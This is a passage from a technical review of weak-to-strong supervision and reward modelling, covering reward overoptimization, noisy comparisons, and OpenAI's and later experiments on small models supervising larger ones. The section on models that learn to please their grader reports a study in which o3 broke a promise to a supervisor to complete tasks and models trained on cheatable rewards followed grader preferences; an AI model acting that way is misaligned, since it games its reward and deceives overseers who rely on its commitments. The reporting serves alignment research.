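These results match the model in direction but not in size. The error fell as a power of k, but more slowly than 1/k². Halder and Pehlevan explain the slower decline with a β above 0, but they inferred β from the same curves, so the fit does not independently test the model. They describe the experiments as qualitative.

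### Reward overoptimization

Developers had seen the harm from too much optimization well before this model. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured it systematically at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Human judgments were too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead, which they called the gold model. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of the gold model's comparisons between pairs of answers. They then optimized a language model's answers against a small reward model and tracked the gold model's score.

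The gold score first rose and then fell. To describe the curves, Gao and colleagues measured how far optimization had moved the distribution of answers. Their measure, D, is the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized and original distributions. For best-of-k, this divergence is ln k − (k − 1)/k. The fitted curves for the gain in gold score are

best-of-k: D(a − bD)

reinforcement learning: D(a − b ln D),

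with different constants a and b for each method. The best-of-k gain is largest at D = a/(2b) and returns to zero at twice that distance. Because D grows so slowly with k, a gain that peaks at 100 answers would disappear only at about 5 million. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-k formula using data up to k = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

With larger reward models, the gold score peaked higher and declined less afterward, and the constants changed smoothly with the logarithm of reward model size. Training on more comparisons also helped, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 were hardly better than chance. A language model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at almost the same D. Penalizing KL divergence during reinforcement learning had the same effect as stopping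 early and did not improve the gold score at a given D.

Gao and colleagues attribute the decline in gold score mainly to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, a reward model might learn that longer answers are better and continue to reward length after it stops helping. Independent errors alone would not explain the decline. If a reward model's score is the gold score plus independent Gaussian noise of the same variance, selecting for a high score selects equally for quality and for noise, so the gold score keeps rising, on average by half as much as the measured score.

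The linear judge produces a similar rise and fall because of its systematic error. But its error levels off at c², while the fitted best-of-k curve declines without limit as D grows. The measurements stop at 60,000 answers, so they do not show which continuation is right for language models.

Using a gold model limits the experiment. The small reward models have the same architecture as the gold model, so they may share some of its errors. The experiment also leaves out any difference between the gold model's scores and what people want.

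### Learning a reward from noisy comparisons

A reward model usually learns from comparisons that record which of two answers a rater preferred. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, notes that such data can identify only differences in reward. Adding the same number to the rewards of all answers to a prompt changes neither how well the model fits the comparisons nor which answer is selected.

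In the simplest linear case, a Gaussian vector x represents each answer, and the answer's true reward is w·x, where w is a vector of weights. The rater prefers the first answer if w·(x₁ − x₂) is positive. The difference x₁ − x₂ is also Gaussian, so the comparison is an ordinary perceptron label for the input x₁ − x₂. The earlier Hebb-rule formula for flipped labels therefore also gives the learned reward's overlap with the true one, where α is now the number of comparisons per dimension.

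*Residual Reward Models* (2025), a robotics paper, distinguishes raters who err equally often on easy and hard pairs from raters who err mostly on close pairs. The second kind of rater resembles the supervisor whose weights receive new random noise for each example. Both do less harm than random label flips at the same error rate.

More comparisons, like more labels, remove only the independent errors. If the raters consistently use the wrong weights, the distance between the judge and the target remains. The same holds when a weaker model supplies the comparisons, as in Burns and colleagues' reward-model experiments.

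### Rewards for whole sequences of decisions

*The RL Perceptron* (Patel, Lee and colleagues, 2023) solves a model of training on rewards. The student is a perceptron that makes a series of L yes-or-no decisions, called an episode, each on a fresh Gaussian input. It never sees the correct decisions, but it receives a reward at the end of the episode if at least n of its decisions match the target's. The update then reinforces all L decisions, including any wrong ones.

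A single decision affects the reward only if exactly n − 1 of the other L − 1 decisions are correct. If fewer are correct, the reward is impossible, and if more are correct, it is given regardless of this decision. The update rule implies that the pull towards the target's direction is proportional to the probability that exactly n − 1 of the others are correct. For L = 13, this probability is as follows.

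| Correct decisions required | Student is right 50% of the time | Student is right 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| All 13 | 0.02% | 54% |
| At least 10 | 5.4% | 1.7% |

A strict reward therefore gives a student early in training almost nothing to learn from, so it stays on a plateau for a long time. A lenient reward makes early learning more than 200 times faster, but it is almost the same for a good student as for a perfect one. In Patel and colleagues' simulations and solved equations, lenient rewards led to faster early progress but lower final accuracy.

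A penalty for failed episodes shortens the plateau because the student learns from failures too. But it also pushes the student away from the correct decisions it made in those episodes. When episodes are long and the penalty is large, the equations have a second stable solution with low accuracy, and a student that starts in a random direction usually converges to it.

Patel and colleagues also trained agents on a modified version of the video game Bossfight, in which the agent has to dodge projectiles for a fixed time. Agents that could survive several hits during training learned faster at first, but agents that lost after a single hit eventually did better when the researchers tested both groups under the one-hit rule. This result supports the trade-off, though the solved model is simpler than the game in that its decisions don't affect later inputs.

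The target itself determines the reward in this model, so the reward contains no false preferences, but its leniency alone is enough to limit the student's accuracy.

### Accurate reward models that teach slowly

The most common measure of a reward model is its accuracy, the share of answer pairs it ranks correctly. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that a perfectly accurate reward model can still make reinforcement learning arbitrarily slow.

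The speed of training depends on how much the reward varies across the answers that the language model is likely to give. Policy gradient methods, which are usually used for this training, make an answer more likely if its reward is above average and less likely if it is below. If all likely answers receive nearly the same reward, these methods barely change the model, even if the rewards rank the answers correctly. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed for a fixed improvement is at least proportional to the variance of the reward to the power −1/3, so a thousandfold smaller variance raises this minimum time tenfold.

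They tested this on Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model, using another reward model's scores as the true reward. One reward model used for training ranked every pair correctly but gave the answers only slightly different scores. Over six passes through the prompts, it raised the true reward much less than reward models that ranked only 59% to 66% of the language model's own answer pairs correctly. For the first couple of passes, training on an imperfect reward model with higher variance raised the true reward more than training on the true reward itself.

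This advantage is mainly in speed. With longer training on an imperfect reward model, the true reward levelled off sooner and sometimes fell, as in the experiments of Gao and colleagues. High variance also does not help if the ranking is poor. In a test of four public reward models, training on the one with the highest variance raised that model's own score the most, but the true reward was no higher because the model was inaccurate.

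Best-of-k selection depends only on how the reward model ranks the answers, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for it. Training also depends on how well the reward model separates the language model's likely answers, so a reward model that is ideal for selection can be a poor choice for training. The same reward model may separate one language model's likely answers well and another's hardly at all. Razin and colleagues prove some of these results only for a simplified model in which each possible answer has its own adjustable parameter.

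### Models that learn to please their grader

In all the solvable models above, the student or proposer receives no information about the judge except its scores. If the judge's preferences changed, a trained student would not change its behavior until it received new scores. A language model, however, can learn that a judge exists, form beliefs about what the judge rewards, and act on those beliefs. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, call this reward-seeking.

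As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, a model's behaviour in training does not reveal whether it is following the grader or doing what the developers want. To distinguish these, Højmark and colleagues changed the model's beliefs. They trained one copy of a model on synthetic documents in which the grader prefers one coding style and another authority, such as the users or the developer's leadership, prefers the opposite. They trained a second copy on documents with these preferences swapped. If each copy adopts the style it believes the grader prefers, the model is following the grader.

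They first tried the method on three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, each trained to please one authority: the grader, the users or the leadership. The method mostly identified the right authority, but the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four tests, as the original model had.

They then applied it to four stages of a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. On average across 14 coding tests, the model's preference for the grader over every other authority grew during the run, while its preferences among the other authorities changed comparatively little.

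The same happened with honesty. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but needed the tool to complete its task. A late version of o3 broke the promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards completed tasks, and 9% if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The documents made both versions more honest than before in nearly every case, so the evidence is the difference between the two beliefs rather than either rate alone.

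Training a model on rewards it can get by cheating strengthened the effect. A version of gpt-oss-120b that other researchers had trained this way shifted its coding style towards the grader's preference by 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original. For Kimi K2.5, another open model, the shift rose from 2 to 15 points.

A better judge guarantees less when the student is reward-seeking. In the model of Halder and Pehlevan, a judge with no error and enough samples gives correct answers. For a reward-seeking student, a perfect judge during training guarantees good behaviour only while the student believes that the same judge is still scoring it. A solvable model of this would need to include information about the judge in the student's input, so that the student could learn to follow either the target or whichever judge is present. Only cases where the target and the judge disagree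 could show which rule the student had learned, as in the example of a student that can predict human errors.

The increase over the o3 run was clear in short programming tasks and in the test with the promise, but weaker and less certain in longer programming exercises and in coding tasks that included a moral dilemma. Højmark and colleagues do not know why, but suggest that these tasks may provoke less reward-seeking or that the models may recall the synthetic documents less often during them.

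## OpenAI's 2023 experiments with small models supervising GPT-4

Burns and colleagues ran their experiments before most of the theory of weak supervision existed, so they did not set out to test it. Their results can usually show only whether an effect goes in the direction the solvable models predict. Checking its size would require quantities that the experiments did not measure, such as how strongly GPT-4's features express each task.

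### Supervisors, students and ceilings

All the models belonged to the GPT-4 family and shared its general architecture and pretraining data, so a "GPT-2-level" supervisor is a small model from that family, not GPT-2 itself. Burns and colleagues used the models after pretraining but before any training as assistants. The largest student was GPT-4 itself, and the supervisors had from about a ten-millionth to a tenth of its pretraining compute.

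For the language tasks, the researchers turned 22 public datasets, on subjects such as ethics, common sense and sentiment, into yes-or-no questions with roughly equal numbers of each answer. They split each dataset in half, keeping related questions together. The supervisor trained on the correct labels for one half, then labelled the other half with a probability for each answer. The student trained on these probabilities for two passes, and the researchers kept the version that agreed best with the supervisor's labels on held-out examples. The ceiling model trained on correct labels instead.

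In the chess task, the models had to find the best first move in a puzzle. The supervisor learned from 50,000 puzzles and labelled another 50,000 with the move it gave the highest probability. In the reward modelling task, the supervisor learned from half of a set of human comparisons between ChatGPT answers and labelled the other half. The human preferences counted as the correct labels.

### Results of plain fine-tuning

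Students outperformed their supervisors in nearly every pairing, but PGR differed greatly between tasks.

| Task | PGR | Effect of a larger student with the same supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| Language classification | Above 20% even for very large gaps, often above 50% for the largest students | PGR rises |
| Chess puzzles | Near 0 with the smallest supervisors, above 40% for some small gaps | PGR falls |
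| Reward modelling | About 10%, almost never above 20% | Little change |

On the language tasks, PGR also rose with the size of the supervisor. In an example by Xue and colleagues, PGR similarly rises as the supervisor's error falls. The supervisor's only useful feature is the correct answer plus noise, and a share η of the feature's variance comes from the answer. The supervisor's error is then 1 − η, on a scale where always answering 0 has an error of 1. A student whose feature is the correct answer itself has an error of (1 − η)², so its PGR is η.

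The student's feature may also contain noise, independent of the supervisor's. If a share s of the feature's variance comes from the answer, the same calculation gives an error of 1 − 2ηs + η²s with unlimited data, and the ceiling error is 1 − s. At s = 0.9, PGR is 27% for a supervisor with η = 0.3 and 44% for one with η = 0.5. If η stays at 0.5 but s is 0.7, PGR falls to 12.5%. Better features in either model can thus raise PGR, as on the language tasks, and a student with poor features gains little, as in reward modelling. The resemblance is only qualitative because η and s are unknown for real tasks.

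This example does not explain why PGR fell with student size in chess. Some chess students with very weak supervisors ended up less accurate than the same model without fine-tuning. GPT-4's pretraining data included chess games, so the weak labels may have erased useful knowledge. Weak labels do this in Moniri and Hassani's model when training continues for too long, though the resemblance is also only qualitative.

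For the largest students, a prompt with five examples labelled by the supervisor worked about as well as plain fine-tuning on all the supervisor's labels, and sometimes better. This fits the idea that weak labels mainly indicate which task to do. In the earlier example of a student that knows the target except for its sign, eleven labels are nearly always enough to determine the sign.

### Overfitting to the supervisor

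When the gap between supervisor and student was large, the student's accuracy in reward modelling often rose and then fell, well before the student had seen every example once. Repeated examples therefore cannot explain the fall. The student was learning patterns in the supervisor's errors. When the gap was small, accuracy usually rose throughout training.

Burns and colleagues calculated how much they would have gained by stopping training at the best moment, which can only be identified with correct labels. Compared with the end of training, PGR would have been about 5 percentage points higher in reward modelling and about 15 points higher on the language tasks. Stopping according to the supervisor's labels gained only about 5 of those 15 points. The true benefit of stopping at the best moment may be slightly smaller, because the best of many noisy measurements tends to be too high.

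Several solvable models produce this rise and fall in accuracy. In the random-feature networks of Oliveira and Paquette, one part of the student's error falls as the student learns more of the target, while another rises as it copies more of the supervisor's random errors. With unlimited training, the two parts add up to the supervisor's error. In Moniri and Hassani's model, accuracy falls instead because the student forgets what it knew from pretraining. The accuracy curves fit either cause, so the match is only qualitative. In both models, the student's error against the supervisor's labels keeps falling after the best time to stop training, which would explain why those labels were a poor guide to when to stop.

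### Agreement between student and supervisor

A perfect student would agree with its supervisor as often as the supervisor is right. Students trained with ordinary fine-tuning often agreed noticeably more than that, so they must have copied some mistakes. For yes-or-no questions, one can calculate how many. Suppose the supervisor is right on 70% of questions, the student is right on 75%, and they agree on 85%. Then both are wrong on 20% of questions, so the student has copied two thirds of the supervisor's mistakes. It has corrected the supervisor on another 10% of questions and made new mistakes on 5%.

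Larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes, although their greater capacity should make copying easier. The linear models in which a student inherits only the errors that its features express again match the direction of the effect but not its size. Burns and colleagues suggest that pretrained models struggle to fit one another's errors, at least with limited fine-tuning data.

Charikar and colleagues present their theorem, that the gain is at least the disagreement, as a precise version of these findings. But the theorem concerns squared error and a convex set of students, while OpenAI fine-tuned whole networks and measured accuracy. For accuracy, the gain cannot exceed the disagreement. In the example above, the disagreement is 15% and the gain is 5%. Mulgund and Pabbaraju's extension to cross-entropy does not cover the experiments either, because it requires a different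 training objective.

The chess results also show that more disagreement does not always bring larger gains. Larger students disagreed more with their supervisors, but their accuracy hardly rose when the supervisors were the smallest models. But *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), a later study of open models, found that across tasks, gains were larger where supervisor and student were less similar.

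Weak labels can improve a student's features even when the student copies some of their mistakes. On some of the language tasks, linear probes trained on correct labels were 72% accurate on the original student and 78% on the student fine-tuned on weak labels. Fine-tuning the whole model on correct labels gave 82%. This qualitatively resembles the theorems of Moniri and Hassani and of Awano and Suzuki, in which weak labels align the first layer with the right directions but the final answers may still be wrong.

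### The auxiliary confidence loss

Burns and colleagues tried to reduce copying by also training the student on its own predictions. Let p be the student's probability that the answer is yes, q the supervisor's, and p̂ the student's prediction rounded to 0 or 1. With CE for cross-entropy and w for the weight on the student's own prediction, the loss is

L = (1 − w) CE(p, q) + w CE(p, p̂).

This is the same as training the student towards the mixture (1 − w)q + wp̂. Suppose the supervisor gives a probability of q = 0.8 and the student gives 0.3, which rounds to p̂ = 0. Plain fine-tuning pulls the student towards 0.8. With w = 0.75, the mixture is 0.2, so the student becomes more confident in its disagreement.

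The weight w starts at 0 and rises over the first fifth of training, to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others, so the supervisor has the most influence at the start. Once w exceeds 0.5, a label can no longer move the student's answer to that question across 50%, though learning from other questions may still change it. The method also adjusts the rounding threshold so that half of the answers in each batch round to yes. Otherwise the student could reinforce its own answers until it gave the same one to every question.

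With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. According to Burns and colleagues, GPT-4 trained this way on labels from a GPT-2-level supervisor typically performed between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. The loss made the student agree less with the supervisor, mainly on questions the supervisor got wrong. In a few cases, the student matched the correct answers better than the labels it had trained on.

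But the loss slightly harmed smaller students and did not work on the ChatGPT preference data. This makes sense if the loss helps only when the student's own predictions are better than the supervisor's labels. The closest solvable counterpart is Takahashi's self-training on clustered inputs, where a student can also improve by learning from model predictions. Self-training fails there when the classes are unequal in size, and Burns and colleagues similarly had poor results with highly unequal classes or without the balanced threshold. The resemblance is qualitative, because Takahashi's student starts from correct labels and has no separate supervisor.

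Most other ways of restraining the student gave no significant improvement, including dropout, restricting fine-tuning to low-rank weight changes, and stronger weight decay, which acts much like a ridge penalty. In the ridge models, a penalty helps if the supervisor has learned too much noise. Here the students already had difficulty fitting the supervisor's errors, so a penalty may have had little left to prevent. Keeping only the supervisor's most confident labels helped when the labels were about 60% accurate, but not at 70% to 80%.

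### Bootstrapping through intermediate sizes

In bootstrapping, the supervisor labels data for a slightly larger model, which then labels data for a larger one, and so on. Burns and colleagues used two intermediate sizes in chess, with 50,000 new puzzles for each step. PGR improved, especially for the largest students, and accuracy kept rising with student size, whereas it had levelled off with plain fine-tuning. In preliminary tests, bootstrapping helped only a little on the language tasks and not at all in reward modelling. They conjecture that it works in chess because chess is the only setting where PGR falls as the gap between supervisor and student widens.

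That may not be the whole explanation. Suppose a supervisor is 20% accurate and three successively larger students have ceilings of 40%, 60% and 80%. If each student recovers 40% of the gap between its supervisor's accuracy and its own ceiling, then supervises the next, accuracy rises to 28%, then 41%, then 56%. Training the largest student directly on the original supervisor's labels would give 44% at the same PGR, so bootstrapping should help even if PGR does not depend on the size of the gap.

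This calculation assumes that a weakly supervised student's labels are as useful as those of an equally accurate supervisor that learned from correct labels. The lack of improvement in reward modelling suggests they are less useful, perhaps because the mistakes that survive one round are also the hardest for the next student to filter out. Errors also persist from one round to the next in the solvable relabelling chains. But every student in those chains has the same features, so nothing in them corresponds to the success in chess.

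### Unsupervised fine-tuning for reward modelling

Results in reward modelling may have been poor because pretrained models do not represent human preferences clearly. Burns and colleagues therefore first trained the student to predict the text of the ChatGPT conversations, including both good and bad answers but not the ratings. This raised PGR by about 10 to 20 percentage points, even though they gave the ceiling model the same extra training. When they also stopped training at the best point, as judged by correct labels, PGR reached about 30% to 40%.

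In the example based on Xue and colleagues, this corresponds to less noise in the student's feature. Raising s from 0.7 to 0.9 lowers the ceiling error from 0.3 to 0.1, but PGR still rises, from 12.5% to 44%. The experiment shows a change in the same direction. However, humans or stronger models had written some of the answers, so those answers may have given the student information that its supervisor lacked.

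### Simulated supervisor errors

The closest matches with theory come from tests in which Burns and colleagues controlled the supervisor's errors. In one set of tests, the supervisor and student were linear classifiers that judged answers to science questions using the same frozen features. The supervisor could use only the first k features, while the student could use all of them and so could copy the supervisor exactly. The student hardly improved on the supervisor, which is close to the PGR of 0 that the projection formula predicts.

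When the labels were equally accurate but the errors were random flips, the student became much more accurate than its labels. A third test used labels from a supervisor with 300 features, with random flips added. The student's accuracy came close to that of the supervisor before the flips, as the theory predicts if random errors average out and systematic ones remain. The theory's value for the final accuracy is therefore roughly right. Its formulas for how many labels the student needs assume Gaussian inputs, so they may not apply to these features.

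They then fine-tuned whole language models on artificial labels that were as accurate as a real supervisor's. They placed the errors on random questions, on the longest or shortest questions, or on those where the ceiling model was most or least confident. PGR varied widely between these cases. Students learned errors on the longest questions faster than they learned a real supervisor's errors. When the errors were random, students often kept improving throughout training. In the perceptron calculations, equally accurate supervisors also produce students that perform differently, but the resemblance is only qualitative.

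In a final test, the researchers made the supervisor trivial to imitate by adding its opinion after each question, such as "I think this is correct." The student could then reproduce the labels by reading them. PGR fell from about 20% on the original tasks to 0.2% with plain fine-tuning, and from about 80% to about 5% with the confidence loss. The plain fine-tuning result closely matches the theory's simplest prediction, that a student able to copy its supervisor fully and without restraint has a PGR of 0.

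### Two differences from human supervision

Burns and colleagues give two main reasons why their results may be too optimistic. The first is that future models may imitate human errors more easily than these students imitated the errors of small models. The test that included the supervisor's opinion in the question is an extreme version of this problem.

A second difference from supervising superhuman models is that the pretraining data contained human-level answers to many of the tasks, at least indirectly. A superhuman model may have acquired abilities that it never saw demonstrated in text, which could make them harder to elicit. To test elicitation without such answers, OpenAI's researchers used AlexNet, an older image classifier with 56.6% accuracy, to supervise linear classifiers on the features of two DINO networks, which had learned from unlabelled images. These students reached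 60.7% and 64.2% accuracy, compared with 63.7% and 74.9% when trained on correct labels, so they recovered 58% and 42% of the gap between AlexNet and those ceilings. This shows that elicitation can work without labels in pretraining, although the students still had useful features for the task.

Training only on examples that people can label correctly would avoid errors in the labels, but it may not help on harder examples. Burns and colleagues trained models on correct solutions to easy chess puzzles. The models did well on average, but on hard puzzles they were no better than the same models without fine-tuning, and sometimes slightly worse.

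### Early replications on open models

The interpretability team at EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, used Qwen1.5 with 0.5 billion parameters to supervise Llama 3 with 8 billion. The team measured performance by how reliably a model ranks correct answers above wrong ones, instead of by accuracy. PGR was positive on all 21 language datasets where the models' performance left room for improvement.

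Results with smaller models were less consistent. In *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Scalable Oversight and Ensemble Learning*, Sang, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-2 models to judge answers to science questions. The table gives the models' accuracies.

| Supervisor | Supervisor's accuracy | GPT-2 Medium student | GPT-2 Large student | GPT-2 XL student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
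| GPT-2 Small | 66.1% | 65.9% | 67.6% | 68.2% |
| GPT-2 Small, another run | 68.5% | 67.2% | 68.0% | 68.5% |
| 17 GPT-2 Small models combined | 68.9% | 67.8% | 68.8% | 68.2% |
| GPT-2 Medium | 69.4% | – | 71.7% | 73.0% |
| 7 GPT-2 Medium models combined | 71.4% | – | 72.7% | 73.8% |

With 2,000 test examples, each accuracy has a standard error of about 1 percentage point, so only the gains with GPT-2 Medium as supervisor are reasonably clear. Compared with the first row, combining 17 small supervisors raised their accuracy by 2.8 points but did not improve the largest student, possibly because combining them removes errors that this student would have filtered out anyway.

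These early tests did not reproduce the large benefit of the confidence loss. EleutherAI found that it did better than plain cross-entropy on 16 of 21 datasets, but the average improvement was not statistically significant. It notes that OpenAI's results also show little effect for models of about this size. *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice* (2025) reports a slight improvement with GPT-2 models judging harmlessness.

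*Vision Superalignment* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compared the same loss with ordinary training on a supervisor's predictions for small photographs. Across five pairs of networks, the difference in accuracy ranged from −0.1 to +1.2 percentage points. The students outperformed their supervisors with either method. But if the supervisors had been trained on the correct labels for the same photographs as the students, as is common in such tests, their predictions would be more accurate on those photographs than on new ones, and the results would overstate weak-to-strong generalization.

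EleutherAI also used the trained student to relabel its training data, then trained a fresh copy on the new labels. Two rounds gave no consistent improvement, which is consistent with the linear chains, where relabelling adds no information about the target. Results generally got worse when EleutherAI dropped or relabelled examples on which simple probes of the student's activations disagreed with the supervisor's labels.

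OpenAI's students gained least on chat preference data, which remained difficult for open models too. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached a performance gap recovered (PGR) of at most 23%. AI agents then found methods that reached up to 97% with the same models.

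## Experiments since 2024 that test the predictions on language models

Researchers have since tested several of the predictions on open language models, mostly with fewer than 15 billion parameters. Anyone can inspect these models' internals, so researchers can measure quantities that OpenAI's experiments left out, such as how much the supervisor's and student's features overlap.

### Disagreement as a predictor of the gain

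If a linear student can express the target, its gain over its supervisor is at least as large as the disagreement between the two, called the misfit. Charikar and colleagues tested this on two language tasks, training only a linear layer on top of frozen features. In one, a BERT model with 110 million parameters learned to grade school essays on six criteria, such as syntax and vocabulary, from the grades that smaller BERT models gave. In the other, a French model with 335 million parameters learned to rate reviews of public services from the ratings of eight other French models. In both tasks, the gain largely followed the misfit. The relation also held in simulations where the students did not form a convex set, a case the theorem does not cover.

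Mulgund and Pabbaraju tested their version for classifiers with the smallest GPT-2 model as the supervisor and the three larger ones as students. The four datasets covered reading comprehension, science questions, common sense and product reviews. Every student had a lower loss than its supervisor. Larger students disagreed more with the supervisor and had lower losses, and on three of the datasets accuracy never fell as student size increased. The misfit still exceeded the gain, but by less when the student averaged more classifiers, as the theorem predicts. They left out a fifth dataset, of human preferences between chat answers, because no model in earlier results seemed to do better than guessing on it.

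These results are weaker evidence than they look because each dataset had only three students, which differed in size. Larger models tend to have better features, so size could explain both the greater disagreement and the lower loss. In OpenAI's chess experiments, larger students of the smallest supervisors also disagreed more, but were hardly more accurate. Unlike OpenAI, neither group fine-tuned whole language models. Xu and colleagues later proved a bound that requires neither a convex set of students nor a target that the student can express, but it guarantees a gain only if the misfit exceeds the remainder term.

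### Overlap between features

One can measure disagreement only after the student has trained, but Xue and colleagues derived a measure that one can calculate beforehand from unlabelled inputs and the two models' features.

For a given set of inputs, let P_w be the projection onto the label patterns that the supervisor's principal features can produce, and let P_s be the same projection for the student. The matrix P_s(I − P_w) removes the part of a label pattern that the supervisor's principal features can produce, then keeps the part of the remainder that the student's can produce. Multiplying the correct labels by this matrix gives the error that the student inherits. The measure is the matrix's norm, the largest factor by which it can multiply the length of a pattern. If each model has one principal feature and the angle between the two features is θ, the norm is sin θ, or 0.5 at 30°.

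In their first language test, Xue and colleagues used 22 embedding models, which turn text into vectors, to supervise a stronger embedding model on two datasets of moral judgments. They trained only linear classifiers, as in the theory. In the second, they used 28 smaller language models to supervise Qwen-7B on science questions, product reviews and reading comprehension, and fine-tuned the whole student. On all five datasets, the student's error correlated strongly with the measure. Among supervisors with at most 8,000 activation dimensions, the measure still predicted the student's error well, although size predicted it poorly.

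This is good evidence that the linear theory identifies a relevant quantity even when the student's features can change during training. The evidence concerns only the ranking of supervisors, since the theory gives only an upper bound on the inherited error. Someone without correct labels would also need another way to choose the calculation's two settings, a cutoff for principal features and a strength of regularization. For Qwen-7B, Xue and colleagues used activations from all layers because the last layer alone gave worse predictions.

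A low norm means that the student will end up close to its ceiling, but not necessarily that it will improve much on the supervisor. If both models have identical features, the norm is 0 and the student loses nothing by learning from the supervisor, but it doesn't improve on it either.

### Overlap between mistakes

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* compares the models' answers instead of their features. Its similarity measure corrects for the fact that accurate models agree often just by being right:

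similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Chance agreement is how often two models would agree, given their accuracies, if their mistakes were independent. For example, two models that are each right on 80% of yes-or-no questions would agree on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of them by chance. If they agree on 84%, their similarity is 0.5. The full measure uses the probabilities the models give to each answer.

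The researchers paired four supervisors of 1 to 3 billion parameters with three students of 7 to 9 billion on 15 of OpenAI's language tasks. They trained each student on its supervisor's labels with OpenAI's confidence loss. The similarity between student and supervisor before this training had a correlation of −0.85 with the student's later improvement, so students less similar to their supervisors tended to improve more.

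Much of this correlation arises because the researchers measured improvement from the student's accuracy before training, and a student naturally improves more if its supervisor starts far ahead of it. On average, the supervisors answered 79.2% of questions correctly and the untrained students 75.1%. With the accuracy gap held constant, the correlation weakens to −0.35, so similarity accounts for about 12% of the remaining variation. The effect is statistically significant and in the direction that the projection models predict, but modest.

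After training, the students answered 82.5% of questions correctly, compared with 86.3% for copies trained on correct labels. These averages give a PGR of about 46%. On questions that the supervisor got wrong and the copy trained on correct labels got right, the student was right 72% of the time. It repeated the supervisor's mistake on the other 28%, even though its own features were good enough to avoid it.

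The student was right on 42% of the questions that the supervisor got right and the copy got wrong. The researchers attribute this to knowledge that the supervisor passed on. They estimate that a student combining everything the supervisor and the copy got right would reach 89.2%. Some of the 42% may be due to chance, since two training runs on the same correct labels would also differ on some questions.

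A supervisor's poor accuracy is not offset by making different mistakes from the student. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) reports that a student with 7 billion parameters improved more with a supervisor of the same size than with one of 1.5 billion. This result fits the projection formula, because a supervisor passes on few mistakes if it is accurate or if the student's features cannot express its mistakes.

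### Are stronger models' mistakes becoming more alike?

By the same similarity measure, more accurate models made more similar mistakes on two sets of hard multiple-choice questions. *Great Models Think Alike* sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with models in its group from other developers. Harder questions raised similarity only slightly, so question difficulty does not seem to explain the trend.

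Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found the same with a simpler measure, how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong. Among 71 models on one public leaderboard, the rate was 60%, compared with 33% if models chose randomly among the wrong answers. Among 349 models on another, it was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more. The regression for the first leaderboard predicts a rate of about 74% for two models from different companies that are both one standard deviation more accurate than average.

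Mistakes in the answer key may account for part of this. When the key is wrong on a question, accurate models will agree on the right answer, and the test will count that as a shared error. Both studies also compare models of different accuracy at a single point in time, so they do not directly show a change over the years.

The trend matters more for panels of similar models than for weak supervision. Kim and colleagues found that two models make the most similar mistakes when both are accurate, whereas a weak supervisor and a strong student differ in accuracy. But if supervisors improve along with students, training may have fewer differences between them to exploit.

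### Filtering the supervisor's labels

Removing wrong labels should help whether the errors are random or systematic, but identifying them is difficult. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) trained a small network to estimate the probability that a supervisor's answer is correct from its last-layer activations at the answer's final token. They trained the network on one dataset with correct labels, then used it to choose the most trustworthy labels in another dataset. The student trains on those chosen labels.

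The table compares students trained on the same number of examples. The random labels are an unfiltered sample of the supervisor's answers. All values are accuracies, and those for multiple choice are averaged over five benchmarks.

| Task | Supervisor | Student | Untrained student | Random weak labels | Filtered weak labels | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | OLMo2-1B (43%) | OLMo2-13B | 73.8% | 74.7% | 80.9% | 81.2% |
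| Multiple choice | Qwen3-0.6B (53%) | Qwen3-14B | 79.4% | 86.0% | 87.1% | 87.0% |
| Competition mathematics | Qwen3-1.7B (4%) | Qwen3-8B | 18.9% | 26.0% | 26.6% | 27.4% |
| Chess puzzles | OLMo2-1B (29%) | OLMo2-13B | 0% | 38.3% | 41.5% | 54.5% |
| Chess puzzles | Qwen3-0.6B (7%) | Qwen3-14B | 0% | 38.1% | 44.1% | 39.9% |

The benefit of filtering varies greatly across models and tasks. For OLMo2-13B on multiple choice, random weak labels recovered 12% of the improvement that correct labels gave, while filtered labels recovered 96%. For Qwen3-8B on mathematics, random labels already recovered 84%, so filtering could add little. In chess, filtering brought the largest Qwen student above the one trained on correct labels but left the OLMo student far below.

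The first row also shows that PGR can be high even when training adds little. The OLMo student trained on random labels has a PGR of 83%, but it had a PGR of 81% before any training because it was already far more accurate than its supervisor. Uzunoğlu and colleagues avoid this problem by using the untrained student's accuracy as the baseline for measuring recovery.

Filters that use no correct labels did less well. With OLMo2-13B, selecting the labels the supervisor considered most probable raised accuracy from 74.7% to 75.1%. Showing the supervisor five worked examples before measuring its confidence raised accuracy to 77.9%, and filtering with a public reward model raised it to 78.4%. EleutherAI had earlier tried to drop doubtful labels using probes of the student's activations, which generally made results worse. In the model of Hara and Hino, no statistic of the supervisor's labels can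 reveal what the supervisor misses. The trained filter has an advantage because it was trained on correct answers to other questions.

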